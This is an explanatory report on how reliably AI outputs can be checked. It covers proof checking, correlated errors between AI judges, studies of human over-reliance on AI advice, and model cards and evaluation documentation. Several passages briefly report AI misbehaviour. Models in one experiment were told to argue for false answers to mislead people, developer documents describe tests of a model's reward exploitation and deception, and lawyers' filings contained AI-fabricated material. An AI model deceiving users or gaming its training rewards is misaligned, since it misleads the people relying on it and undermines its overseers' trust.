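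The checking programs could also contain mistakes. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean's users send important proofs through several checkers by different programmers, in the hope that a bug in one will not be in the others. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and several were found. Breitner therefore built a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound. It was among the programs that accepted the Riemann proof.

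These checks determine whether the proof establishes its final formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. If it left out a condition, Lean might correctly accept a proof of a much easier theorem. The risk was small here. Loeffler and Stoll had published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), 16 months before the proof appeared, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the version in Mathlib. Two separate programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that version exactly.

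In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove a conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who heard only that the paper "comes with Lean code" might assume that a computer had checked the proof of the conjecture.

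The Riemann proof also shows that errors can be detectable even in work that is very hard to understand. Mathematicians still have to work out and explain the new ideas in those 17 million lines, but they can already be more certain of the result than of many short proofs they understand well.

Contracts have no equivalent of Lean, but the firm could make part of the agent's work checkable. It could require the agent to quote every standard clause it claims to have found, with a page number, and have a program confirm that the words are on that page. To call a contract complete, the agent would have to quote text from it as the liability cap, and the program would easily catch an invented clause. A person would still have to judge whether the quoted words really cap the firm's liability and whether a later amendment deletes them.

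### Checkers that share blind spots

Where no program can check the output, a company may ask a second AI model to check the first. This works well only if the two models make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim:

> shared error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

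Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each checker accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent checkers would both accept 0.5% of false claims. If the weaker checker also accepted every false claim that the better one accepts, they would both accept 5%, ten times as many, even though each checker would be as accurate as before.

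Suppose the firm's agent and a second agent are each wrong on 5% of contracts. If their errors were independent, the second agent would catch 95% of the first one's errors, and 0.25% of contracts would get through with an undetected mistake. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the second agent would catch about two thirds of the first one's errors, and 1.7% of contracts would get through with an undetected mistake.

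A correlation of 0.3 between two models' errors is realistic. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on five sets of claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity as well as its written answers. With one method of reading internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. With a second method, the averages were 0.42 and 0.35. Choosing a checker from a different family therefore made errors less correlated, but it hardly changed how often both models accepted a false claim. That rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with the first method and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with the second, because it also depends on how accurate each model is.

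Larger studies have found the same tendency. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When one model was used to grade others, it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked mistakes it shared with them as correct.

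Adding more checkers soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. The formula for the effective number of tests, applied to judges instead of contracts, gives

> 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

so the nine judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. When all nine gave the same verdict, they were right 90.9% of the time, although independent judges of their accuracy would almost never have been unanimous and wrong. Being "right" in this test meant agreeing with the majority of 100 people, who often disagreed among themselves, so the judges' errors may be less clear-cut than errors about a contract.

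Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails, and voting can't correct an error that every model makes. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same mathematics problems, and all 67 were wrong on 5.2% of them. A standard statistical model built from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The models all failed on only 17 problems, so the 95% confidence interval for the measured rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. A faulty answer key would also make every model look wrong. All the models failed on 7.9% of programming tasks.

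A simple check can expose some shared errors without anyone knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues give each model a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this method revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written answers. In the other cases, the models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks the same as a correct verdict to anyone who doesn't know the answer. The firm could ask an agent whether a contract has a liability cap and, separately, whether it lacks one. But an agent that had overlooked the amendment on page 80 would probably give wrong answers that were consistent with each other, so the check would miss the error.

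For the firm, a program that matches quotations and a trainee who knows where amendments are easy to miss will probably add more than a second and third language model, because they fail for different reasons than language models do. The managers can test this by giving all the checks the same planted errors and counting how many none of them catch.

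## How well people match their reliance to a system's accuracy

When the trainee who checks the agent's reports disagrees with one, she has to decide whether to believe the agent or herself. Psychologists have studied such decisions for decades, mostly with human advisers.

### Measuring reliance

Many experiments use a design called the judge-advisor system. A participant, the judge, answers a question alone, sees advice and then answers again. Because the researchers know the first answer, they can tell a judge who followed the advice from one who already agreed with it.

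If the question has a few fixed answers, researchers can use the switch fraction. This is the share of initial disagreements after which the judge adopts the advice. For numerical estimates they use the weight of advice:

> weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses that a jar holds 600 beans, is advised that it holds 800 and settles on 700 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. This weight can become extreme when the advice is close to the first guess. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, mention a change from 600 to 4,480 after advice of 544, which gives a weight of −69.3. They excluded such values from their analysis.

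Neither measure shows whether following the advice was wise. Suppose two trainees, Anna and Ben, each judge whether 100 contracts are complete before seeing the agent's verdicts. Each disagrees with the agent on 40 contracts, and the agent is right on 20 of those.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the agent is right | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Switches when the agent is wrong | 2 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
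| Switch fraction | 50% | 50% |
| Final agreement with the agent | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong final verdicts among the 40 | 4 | 20 |

Anna and Ben agree with the agent equally often overall, even though Ben could have done as well by tossing a coin. Researchers therefore also report the over-reliance rate (the share of wrong advice that people adopt) and the under-reliance rate (the share of right advice that they reject). Both rates are 10% for Anna and 50% for Ben.

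These rates usually leave out cases where the person's first answer already matched the advice, because the person has no visible decision to make. As a result, they don't count errors that the person and the AI share. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that having to answer first makes people think about the question. Over-reliance may therefore be worse among users who go straight to the AI.

### Advisers with good and bad records

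Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people adjust their reliance to an adviser's track record. They wrote 30 deliberately hard two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. In a preliminary test, 90 students got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing.

Participants answered all 30 questions, then discussed five of them with an adviser in short text conversations. The adviser was usually a language model told to argue for a particular answer, whether or not that answer was true. For each participant, the adviser was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

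After exclusions, the four experiments had 123, 128, 420 and 386 participants. Those in the first three were undergraduates at one American university, and those in the fourth were American adults recruited online, some of whom played the adviser. The third experiment gives the clearest test of feedback because only some participants, chosen at random, learned the correct answer after each conversation. It left out the adviser that was right half the time.

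| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Switched in the fifth, with feedback | Switched in the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, participants followed the helpful adviser far more often than the unhelpful one. Without feedback, they followed the unhelpful adviser slightly more often, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

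Every switch counted in the 67% was a mistake, however. The last question in this experiment was the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser was always wrong about it. These participants had reasonably learned to trust an adviser with a perfect record, and that trust led them to abandon a right answer the first time the adviser was wrong.

In the first two experiments, participants were unsure about the last question, and they switched to the adviser's answer much more often. With feedback, 95% followed the adviser that had always been right, 80% the one that had been right half the time, and 61% the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%. Participants who had received feedback rated the always-wrong adviser only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet most still followed it. So asking users whether they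 trust a system is a poor way to predict whether they will act on its errors.

People also seem to start with high trust in AI and lose it, rather than build it up. In the fourth experiment, which gave everyone feedback, participants who disagreed with the model in their first conversation switched to its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisers. By the last conversation, 90% followed a model that had always been right and 55% followed one that had been right half the time. A human adviser's record made little difference, with 51% following advisers who had always been right and 45% following those who had been right half the time.

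Even without feedback, some participants might have recognised a bad argument. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the truth of the advice did not depend on the adviser's record. Models persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. Arguing for the truth gave models an estimated advantage of about 17 percentage points with people who were 90% confident in their first answer, but only about one point with people who were 50% confident and so felt more need for advice.

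The models in these experiments were trying to mislead people about half the time or more, whereas most errors in ordinary use are inadvertent. Participants earned nothing extra for right answers, and they had only five short conversations, while people get to know a product over months. Jones and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people did adjust how much they relied on human advisers, even without feedback. In one, the advisers estimated the dates of historical events, and a wildly wrong date may have been enough to show that an adviser knew little. A fluent argument for one of two plausible options gives people less evidence of whether the adviser is reliable.

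### Telling people about a system's limits

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, May 2026) reported an experiment on whether a good introduction could help people match their reliance to a system's accuracy. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) The researchers showed 418 people in the UK, a sample representative by age, sex and region, 15 predictions by an AI system that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a separate score for how reliable the prediction was likely to be, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy.

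Participants first saw one of five introductions. One had no examples, one had two confident predictions, one had two unconfident predictions, and one had one of each. The fifth also had one of each and disclosed a limitation by showing that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

Only this last introduction had a reliable effect compared with the one without examples, and it made people trust the system more. Their average trust in individual predictions was 73 out of 100, compared with 67 for those who saw no examples, and their estimates of the system's accuracy were also about 6 points higher. Perhaps participants took candour as a sign of competence, but the experiment did not test this.

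More trust is an improvement only if people trusted the system too little before. Ventura and colleagues therefore measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and six measures of the model's performance. The disclosure made a significant difference in three of the six comparisons for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy, but no reliable difference to scores on a general questionnaire about trust in the system. The article gives no overall size for the change in calibration, so the 6-point rise in trust is the clearest measure of the disclosure's effect.

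Rating 15 cases did not noticeably improve calibration, but the evidence is thin. Average trust fell slightly over time, but the researchers' attempts to model calibration over time failed. Participants also never learned which predictions were right, and Jones and colleagues' results suggest that people learn little without that information.

Participants saw one of five sets of cases, and which set they saw explained about 31% of the variation in trust calibration, the distance between their trust and the model's accuracy. The introductions added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues infer that people noticed differences in the quality of the predictions, but the 31% doesn't show this. The model's accuracy differed between sets, so calibration would have varied even if everyone had given the same trust rating. The sets explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.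 The study also measured only stated trust, and nobody had to act on a prediction.

### Accuracy figures, confidence scores, explanations and sources

A stated accuracy figure affects people before they have used a system. Jones and colleagues cite 2019 experiments by Yin and others in which people relied more on systems that researchers described as more accurate. In a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin, both stated and observed accuracy affected trust more than the confidence shown with each prediction did. The vendor's claim of 95% accuracy would therefore probably influence the firm's staff, but they could not use it to work out which reports to doubt.

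A confidence score for each answer could help people match their reliance to a system's accuracy, if the score were accurate. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people guess where photographs of cities were taken, with advice from an AI. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. The advice improved people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when the stated confidence matched the AI's accuracy, 7.2 when it was too high and 6.5 when it was too low. Only about a quarter of people noticed that an AI was overconfident or underconfident.

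The researchers then gave another 126 people feedback on each practice task and told them whether the AI's confidence was too high, too low or about right. This time, about three quarters recognised the problem. They followed the overconfident AI's wrong advice less often but also rejected its correct advice more often, and overall they did no better.

People may not act in line with a model's probabilities even when those probabilities are well calibrated. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, showed people forecasts of rain and of loan repayment. Correcting the model's probabilities did not bring people's decisions into line with the forecasts. Decisions matched the forecasts more closely when the researchers also adjusted for people's tendency to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher, so that an 80% chance might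 appear as 90%. This method aims for closer agreement with the model, which doesn't necessarily make decisions better. It would also mislead anyone who used the displayed number in a calculation, such as the firm's managers with their 98% threshold.

A large 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, reviewed by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, found that explanations can make people rely more on an answer whether or not it is right. Links to sources and visible inconsistencies in an explanation reduced reliance on wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. If so, quotations with page numbers would help the firm more than a paragraph on the agent's reasoning.

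They also think it is promising to tell users where a system tends to fail, although few studies have tried this. In a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues, such descriptions helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. For the firm, one such description would be "wrong on a fifth of scanned contracts."

### Less over-reliance without better reliance

Bo and colleagues compared three interventions in a trial with 400 people recruited online. Participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o. The researchers had arranged for the advice on the LSAT questions to be right half the time. One group saw the plain advice. For the others, the researchers added a disclaimer asking people to verify the information, highlighted the words where the model's confidence was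 lower, or removed the final answer so people had to work it out from the argument.

These are the results for the LSAT questions, leaving out cases where people already agreed with the advice.

| Form of the advice | Wrong advice adopted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% |
| With a disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| With the answer left implicit | 37% | 42% |

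Highlighting reduced over-reliance by 18 percentage points but raised under-reliance by 14. People became more sceptical of all the advice without getting much better at telling right advice from wrong. The share of good decisions rose only from 55% to 57% when right and wrong advice were equally common. If nine tenths of the advice had been right and people had reacted the same way, the share would have fallen from 64% to 53%.

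The increase in people rejecting correct advice was not statistically significant on the LSAT questions, but the same trade-off was clearer with the bean jars. Leaving out the final number significantly reduced both the share of people who moved towards bad advice, from 85% to 57%, and the share who moved towards good advice, from 91% to 67%. An intervention can therefore reduce over-reliance without improving appropriate reliance.

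The disclaimer seems to be an exception, since people who saw it made fewer mistakes of both kinds on the LSAT questions, but this may have been luck. The improvement was the only significant result among twelve comparisons of how much more readily people adopted right advice than wrong advice, and it did not appear on the jars. Blanchard and colleagues also report a 2026 trial by Kıyak and others in which the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

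Making people commit to an answer before they see advice reduces over-reliance, according to a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues that Ventura and colleagues cite. But this is not enough on its own, since everyone in Bo and colleagues' trial had to answer first, and those who saw plain advice still adopted 56% of the wrong advice that contradicted their answers.

General scepticism can still help when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose the firm's staff reacted to highlighting as the LSAT participants did, and redid by hand every contract whose report they rejected. If the agent is right 95% of the time, accepting fewer wrong reports would save an average of 45 dollars per contract, while rejecting more right ones would cost about 13 dollars. Highlighting would lose the firm money if a wrong report cost only 100 dollars. Bo and colleagues also conclude that designers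 should decide which mistake matters more in each use.

### From lay participants to professionals

Most of this evidence comes from students and online workers doing unfamiliar tasks for little or no reward. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 papers on attempts to calibrate trust. They found no field studies, and only eight of the 61 laboratory studies recruited experts.

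Professionals may do better. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, reliance depends partly on how able people think they are and what they stand to lose, and professionals usually have more knowledge and more at stake. They may also ask better questions. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2026 trial by Bean, Payne and others in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. The AI models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their ordinary resources. A doctor might get more out of the same models.

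Expertise may help less than these reasons suggest. In Jones and colleagues' first three experiments, people who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to mislead about it, although people who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to mislead. But only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", so these results are weak evidence about real specialists.

There is little direct evidence on professionals. Blanchard and colleagues cite Dell'Acqua and others' field experiment with management consultants as evidence that even experts may struggle to tell which tasks an AI will do badly. They also cite a 2025 survey in which knowledge workers who had more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported more. The survey cannot show which caused which. Lawyers have a professional duty to check their citations, yet by May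 2026 a public database listed 1,434 legal cases involving material that an AI made up. This figure is not an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers checked properly.

The percentages from experiments on laypeople should not be applied to lawyers or doctors. But there is little reason to assume professionals can judge an AI's reliability without feedback, especially on questions they could not have answered themselves.

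### Whether users get the feedback they need

Jones and colleagues' results indicate that people adjust their reliance on an AI system after a few prompt, clear corrections. Many uses of AI probably don't provide such corrections, although no experiment described here measured how often ordinary users get timely feedback. A programmer may learn within seconds that a piece of code doesn't run, but someone who follows advice about a diet or a career may wait years for a result, and even then may not know whether the advice caused it.

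The encouraging finding also needs qualifying. Most participants who were unsure of an answer followed an adviser they had just seen fail four times out of four. In Li and colleagues' experiment, feedback and disclosure also made people reject good advice.

The firm could supply its own feedback. Each week, the lawyer who rereads some of the agent's reports could tell the trainee which were right and which were wrong, with separate results for typed and scanned contracts. The trainee should hear about the right ones too, because if she hears only about errors she may learn to reject everything.

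The trainee's experience alone would still not be enough, because she would have to tell an agent that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 99% of the time. That is a much finer distinction than the one Jones and colleagues' participants faced, between an adviser that was always right and one that was always wrong. Over 20 reports, the better agent would have an 82% chance of making no mistakes, and the worse one a 36% chance. She could work with either for weeks and form the same impression, so the managers should give her a written count of the agent's errors over several hundred contracts.

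## Model cards and other documentation

Until the firm has the agent, it can't count the agent's errors on several hundred contracts, so the managers depend mainly on what the vendor and the company that trained the underlying model have written about their products. The best-known such document is the model card, a short structured description of a model's uses, test results and limits.

### The original model card

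Makers of electronic parts publish datasheets that give each part's performance under different test conditions. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) argued that AI developers should publish similar documents for their models. Companies had sold face-recognition systems without documenting the systems' faults. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, discovered one fault when such systems failed to detect her face. The proposed card would be one or two pages long and have nine sections.

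| Section | What the developer writes | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | Whether the card describes the version on offer |
| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses that are out of scope | Whether the reader's own use is among them |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance, and which of these the developer tested | Whether the tests covered the reader's conditions |
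| Metrics | Measures of performance, reasons for choosing them, and how the developer estimated uncertainty | Whether the score counts the errors that matter to the reader |
| Evaluation data | The test data, why the developer chose it, and any processing | Whether the test resembles the reader's cases |
| Training data | The same details, or a basic outline if the data is secret | Whether the model may have seen the test |
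| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Whether a good average hides a bad result |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps to reduce them | Whether the developer considered a risk the reader knows about |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing, and advice on use | What to test before relying on the model |

Mitchell and colleagues most emphasize breaking down the results, including by combinations of factors. They illustrate why with a failed 1976 lawsuit in which a Black woman accused General Motors of discrimination. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people, so it could not be discriminating against Black women. But the women it hired as secretaries were white, and the Black people it hired for its factories were men.

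One of their two sample cards describes a program that detects smiles in photographs. When the program reported that an older man was smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. It also missed more real smiles among men as a whole. The card has four error rates because different users care about different mistakes. For the contract firm, the most important would be the false omission rate, which here is the share of contracts missing a clause among those the agent calls complete.

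The other sample card covers two versions of a program that rates how "toxic" an online comment is. The first version performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better. A card for either version would therefore mislead someone using the other.

The proposal's main weakness, which Mitchell and colleagues pointed out themselves, is that a card's accuracy depends on its creator's honesty. They doubted that cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones, and recommended using them alongside other tools, such as audits by outsiders.

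### System cards, benchmark cards and evaluation reports

Customers usually buy a product built around a model, and the rest of the product affects the results, as Fable 5's safety filter did on command-line work. A system card describes the whole deployed system, including such safeguards. But developers use the names "model card" and "system card" loosely. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) notes that people use either name for the safety reports that accompany new models.

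These reports now cover far more than the original card did. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed documentation from five leading developers. OpenAI's documents for GPT-5 covered test attacks by several outside groups, biological and cybersecurity risks, and tests for deception. Anthropic's documents for Claude 4.5 included studies of the model's internal workings and of its tendency to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded during training. Meta's documents for Llama 4 gave more attention to environmental impact. A reader comparing the three on a particular risk may find that only one discusses it in detail.

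A benchmark card explains what a benchmark measures and how to interpret the results, and many models' documents can link to the same card. An evaluation report describes a particular round of testing, including the prompts, the number of runs and the scoring. For the contract agent, a system card would describe the agent, a benchmark card would describe the set of test contracts, and an evaluation report would describe how the vendor got 95%. The firm needs these three more than it needs a model card, which would describe the language model that the vendor licenses.

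### EvalCards and Evaluation Cards

Two recent proposals for reporting test results have confusingly similar names. EvalCards, from November 2025, is a form that a developer fills in for one model. Evaluation Cards, from June 2026, is an online system that gathers published results for thousands of models and flags what is missing.

In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and grouped the problems they found into three kinds. Readers often cannot repeat a test, find and understand its results, or challenge a claim they think is wrong. The EvalCards form therefore lists the languages and types of input tested, and gives the benchmark, metric and prompting method behind every score. It also has space for risk assessments by named outsiders.

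Dhar and colleagues tried to fill in the form for three existing models from public documents. The developer of Qwen3-4B-Base had announced training in 119 languages, but the team could list only 63 that the tests covered. For Gemini Flash 2.0, the team found 13 benchmark scores but could not establish the metric for any. The developer of OLMo 2 had published more, but gave its safety results as a single average of 80.6 across six datasets, so a reader could not tell whether the model did badly on one of them. None of the three completed forms has an entry for an outside risk assessment. The team has not yet tested whether the form helps readers.

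Evaluation Cards, the system that Reuel and colleagues built, takes test results from a community database, benchmark descriptions that a language model has compiled from published sources, and model details from public catalogues. It therefore does not depend on developers to fill in a form. It then matches different names for the same thing, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4", and assigns each score a place in a five-level hierarchy. The example below is GPT-5's score on MATH.

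| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that combines several benchmarks (not every benchmark belongs to one) | Artificial Analysis's collection |
| Benchmark | One test with its own data and scoring | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the test | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The system then works out four signals. The reproducibility signal shows whether the record includes the settings needed to repeat the test. At a minimum, these are the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and the maximum output length. Tests of agents also need details such as the surrounding software and the limits on each run. The completeness signal is the share of 28 documentation fields that have an entry. The provenance signal shows whether the developer or someone else reported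 the score, and lists known risks of the benchmark. The comparability signal flags scores for the same model and test that differ by more than 5% between set-ups or organisations.

Reuel and colleagues applied this to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. Of the records, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, and 98.2% had a single source. The median benchmark had 10.7% of its documentation. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The outsiders' records for these pairs contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records contained none.

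These figures describe only what was entered in the database. A developer may have published a setting in a long PDF without anyone adding it to the database, and a score with a missing setting can still be correct. But a buyer comparing models on a leaderboard would have the same difficulty finding the setting.

When several organisations had reported scores for the same model with the same metric, the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups, or 51.9%. Among all the pairs of model and benchmark with results from more than one party, only 7.2% had a difference that large, so the 51.9% doesn't mean that half of all published scores are unreliable. Some differences above 5% could also be due to chance. On a test with 30 questions, two more correct answers raise the score by 6.7 points. The 51.9% is good evidence that a buyer should look for a second result, but it doesn't show which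 organisation was right.

### What developers disclose in practice

Nearly every popular open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) now has a card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and found cards for 498. About three quarters had fields about safety. But many safety sections contained only general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", with no details of how anyone had tested it or when it failed.

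Chae and colleagues found that download counts explained less than 1% of the variation in the depth of model cards, while the developer's identity mattered much more. They measured depth by counting safety-related keywords, a crude method because a card can mention bias ten times without giving any results. Their finding still suggests that buyers should not assume a popular model has good documentation.

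Model cards cover technical details more often than risks. In Mamirov and colleagues' sample of 100 Hugging Face cards, more than 90% covered the model's design and its test metrics, about 65% mentioned safety testing and about 60% mentioned out-of-scope uses. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use the model. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten cards with published guidelines on AI ethics. All ten discussed the quality of the data, training or results, but none explained how the developer would keep the model accurate over time, which a buyer who will use a model for years needs to know.

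Longer technical reports have gaps too. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined a random sample of 40 reports on open-weight models. Only eight of the developers had rerun all the competing models under the same set-up as their own, and 22 had copied some or all of the competitors' scores from other reports. When scores are copied, a difference between two models may come from the prompts or scoring instead of the models. Eight reports included any third-party evaluation. Four gave results from more than one training run, all from before 2024, so readers of the recent reports cannot tell how much of a model's advantage was luck in training.

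Language models from competing companies did the coding for this study, and no person has yet checked it. But a program confirmed that every passage the models quoted was in the report, and the two main coders agreed well on these items. The sample also leaves out models without a linked research paper, which are the least documented.

Reed and colleagues looked more closely at tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They used STREAM, a checklist for reporting such tests, to assess three reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The checklist covers items such as the number of questions, how the testers got the model's best performance, and how well human experts did. Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed.

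Of 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one developer, and another eight were partly met. No developer met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, fully describing the elicitation, and stating what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. Individual tests usually had much worse documentation than these totals suggest. The best-documented test in the Gemini report at least partly met only five of the 19 criteria that applied. Two people independently assessed most of the tests, and the companies could object before the results were final. The reports are more than 18 months old, so they are weak evidence about what these companies publish today.

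Two of Reed and colleagues' examples show how one missing detail can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a test about solving problems in virology laboratories, which suggests that the newer model was no more capable. But OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, with one correct answer to each question. On the version that the test's makers recommend, where a model has to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. In the Gemini report, Google DeepMind compared its model only with earlier Gemini models. After Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model turned out to be ahead of them on three of the six tests and possibly level on the rest. (On the virology test, the experts had taken the harder version, so that comparison flatters the model.)

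The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores whole companies on 100 items, including their training data, testing and monitoring of use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, which readers need to know to judge contamination.

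Part of that fall comes from changes to the index itself. Stanford CRFM's summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the index's researchers set stricter criteria for several items and scored four companies for the first time. All four scored poorly or, like xAI, came last. Among companies scored in both years, Amazon lost 2 points and Anthropic 5, but Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37. Some of the decline does reflect reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

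Documentation scores also depend heavily on what the scorers ask. Mamirov and colleagues used language models to grade public documents against their own checklist, and xAI scored about 80%, among the best. Their checklist gives 45% of the marks to safety tests and critical risks, whereas the index has many items on data, computing power and use after release. The contract firm couldn't judge from either score whether it could rely on a particular product.

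### What the law requires

The European Union and California both require some developers to document their models. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that supply general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to regulators who ask. They must also explain the model's capabilities and limits to businesses that build products on it. Open-source models are exempt from these duties unless they pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Dhar and colleagues note that for models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires evaluations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

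The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that follow it fill in a standard documentation form and, for models with systemic risk, send a detailed safety report to the EU's AI Office. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the code scored slightly higher on the transparency index than those that had not, but this may be because more open companies were more willing to sign.

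California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish a report with each new one. The report must cover the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks and describe how far outside evaluators took part. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks.

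Neither law would give the contract firm the figures it needs. Much of the EU documentation goes to regulators and business customers instead of the public, and SB 53 focuses on catastrophes. Chae and colleagues also note that the computing-power thresholds exclude many open-weight models. But the vendor builds its agent on another company's model, so EU law may entitle it to that company's documentation. The firm's managers could ask the vendor to show them the parts that affect their contracts.

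### A card for the contract agent

Suppose the advertised 95% comes from a test in which the vendor's agent was right on 1,900 of 2,000 contracts. A short model card could break down that figure.

| Entry | What the vendor writes | Effect on the firm's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.2, tested in March 2026 on a licensed model | The firm asks for notice of any change |
| Intended use | Finding missing standard clauses in English contracts | None, because this is what the firm wants |
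| Typed contracts | Right on 1,584 of 1,600 | Unchecked use could pay |
| Scanned contracts | Right on 316 of 400 | Staff keep reviewing these by hand |
| Missing clauses in the typed contracts | 80 contracts lacked one, and the agent overlooked 16 | The firm finds out how many of its own contracts lack one |
| Amendments | Not tested | Staff review contracts with amendments by hand |
| Training data | Not disclosed | The firm tests the agent on its own private files |
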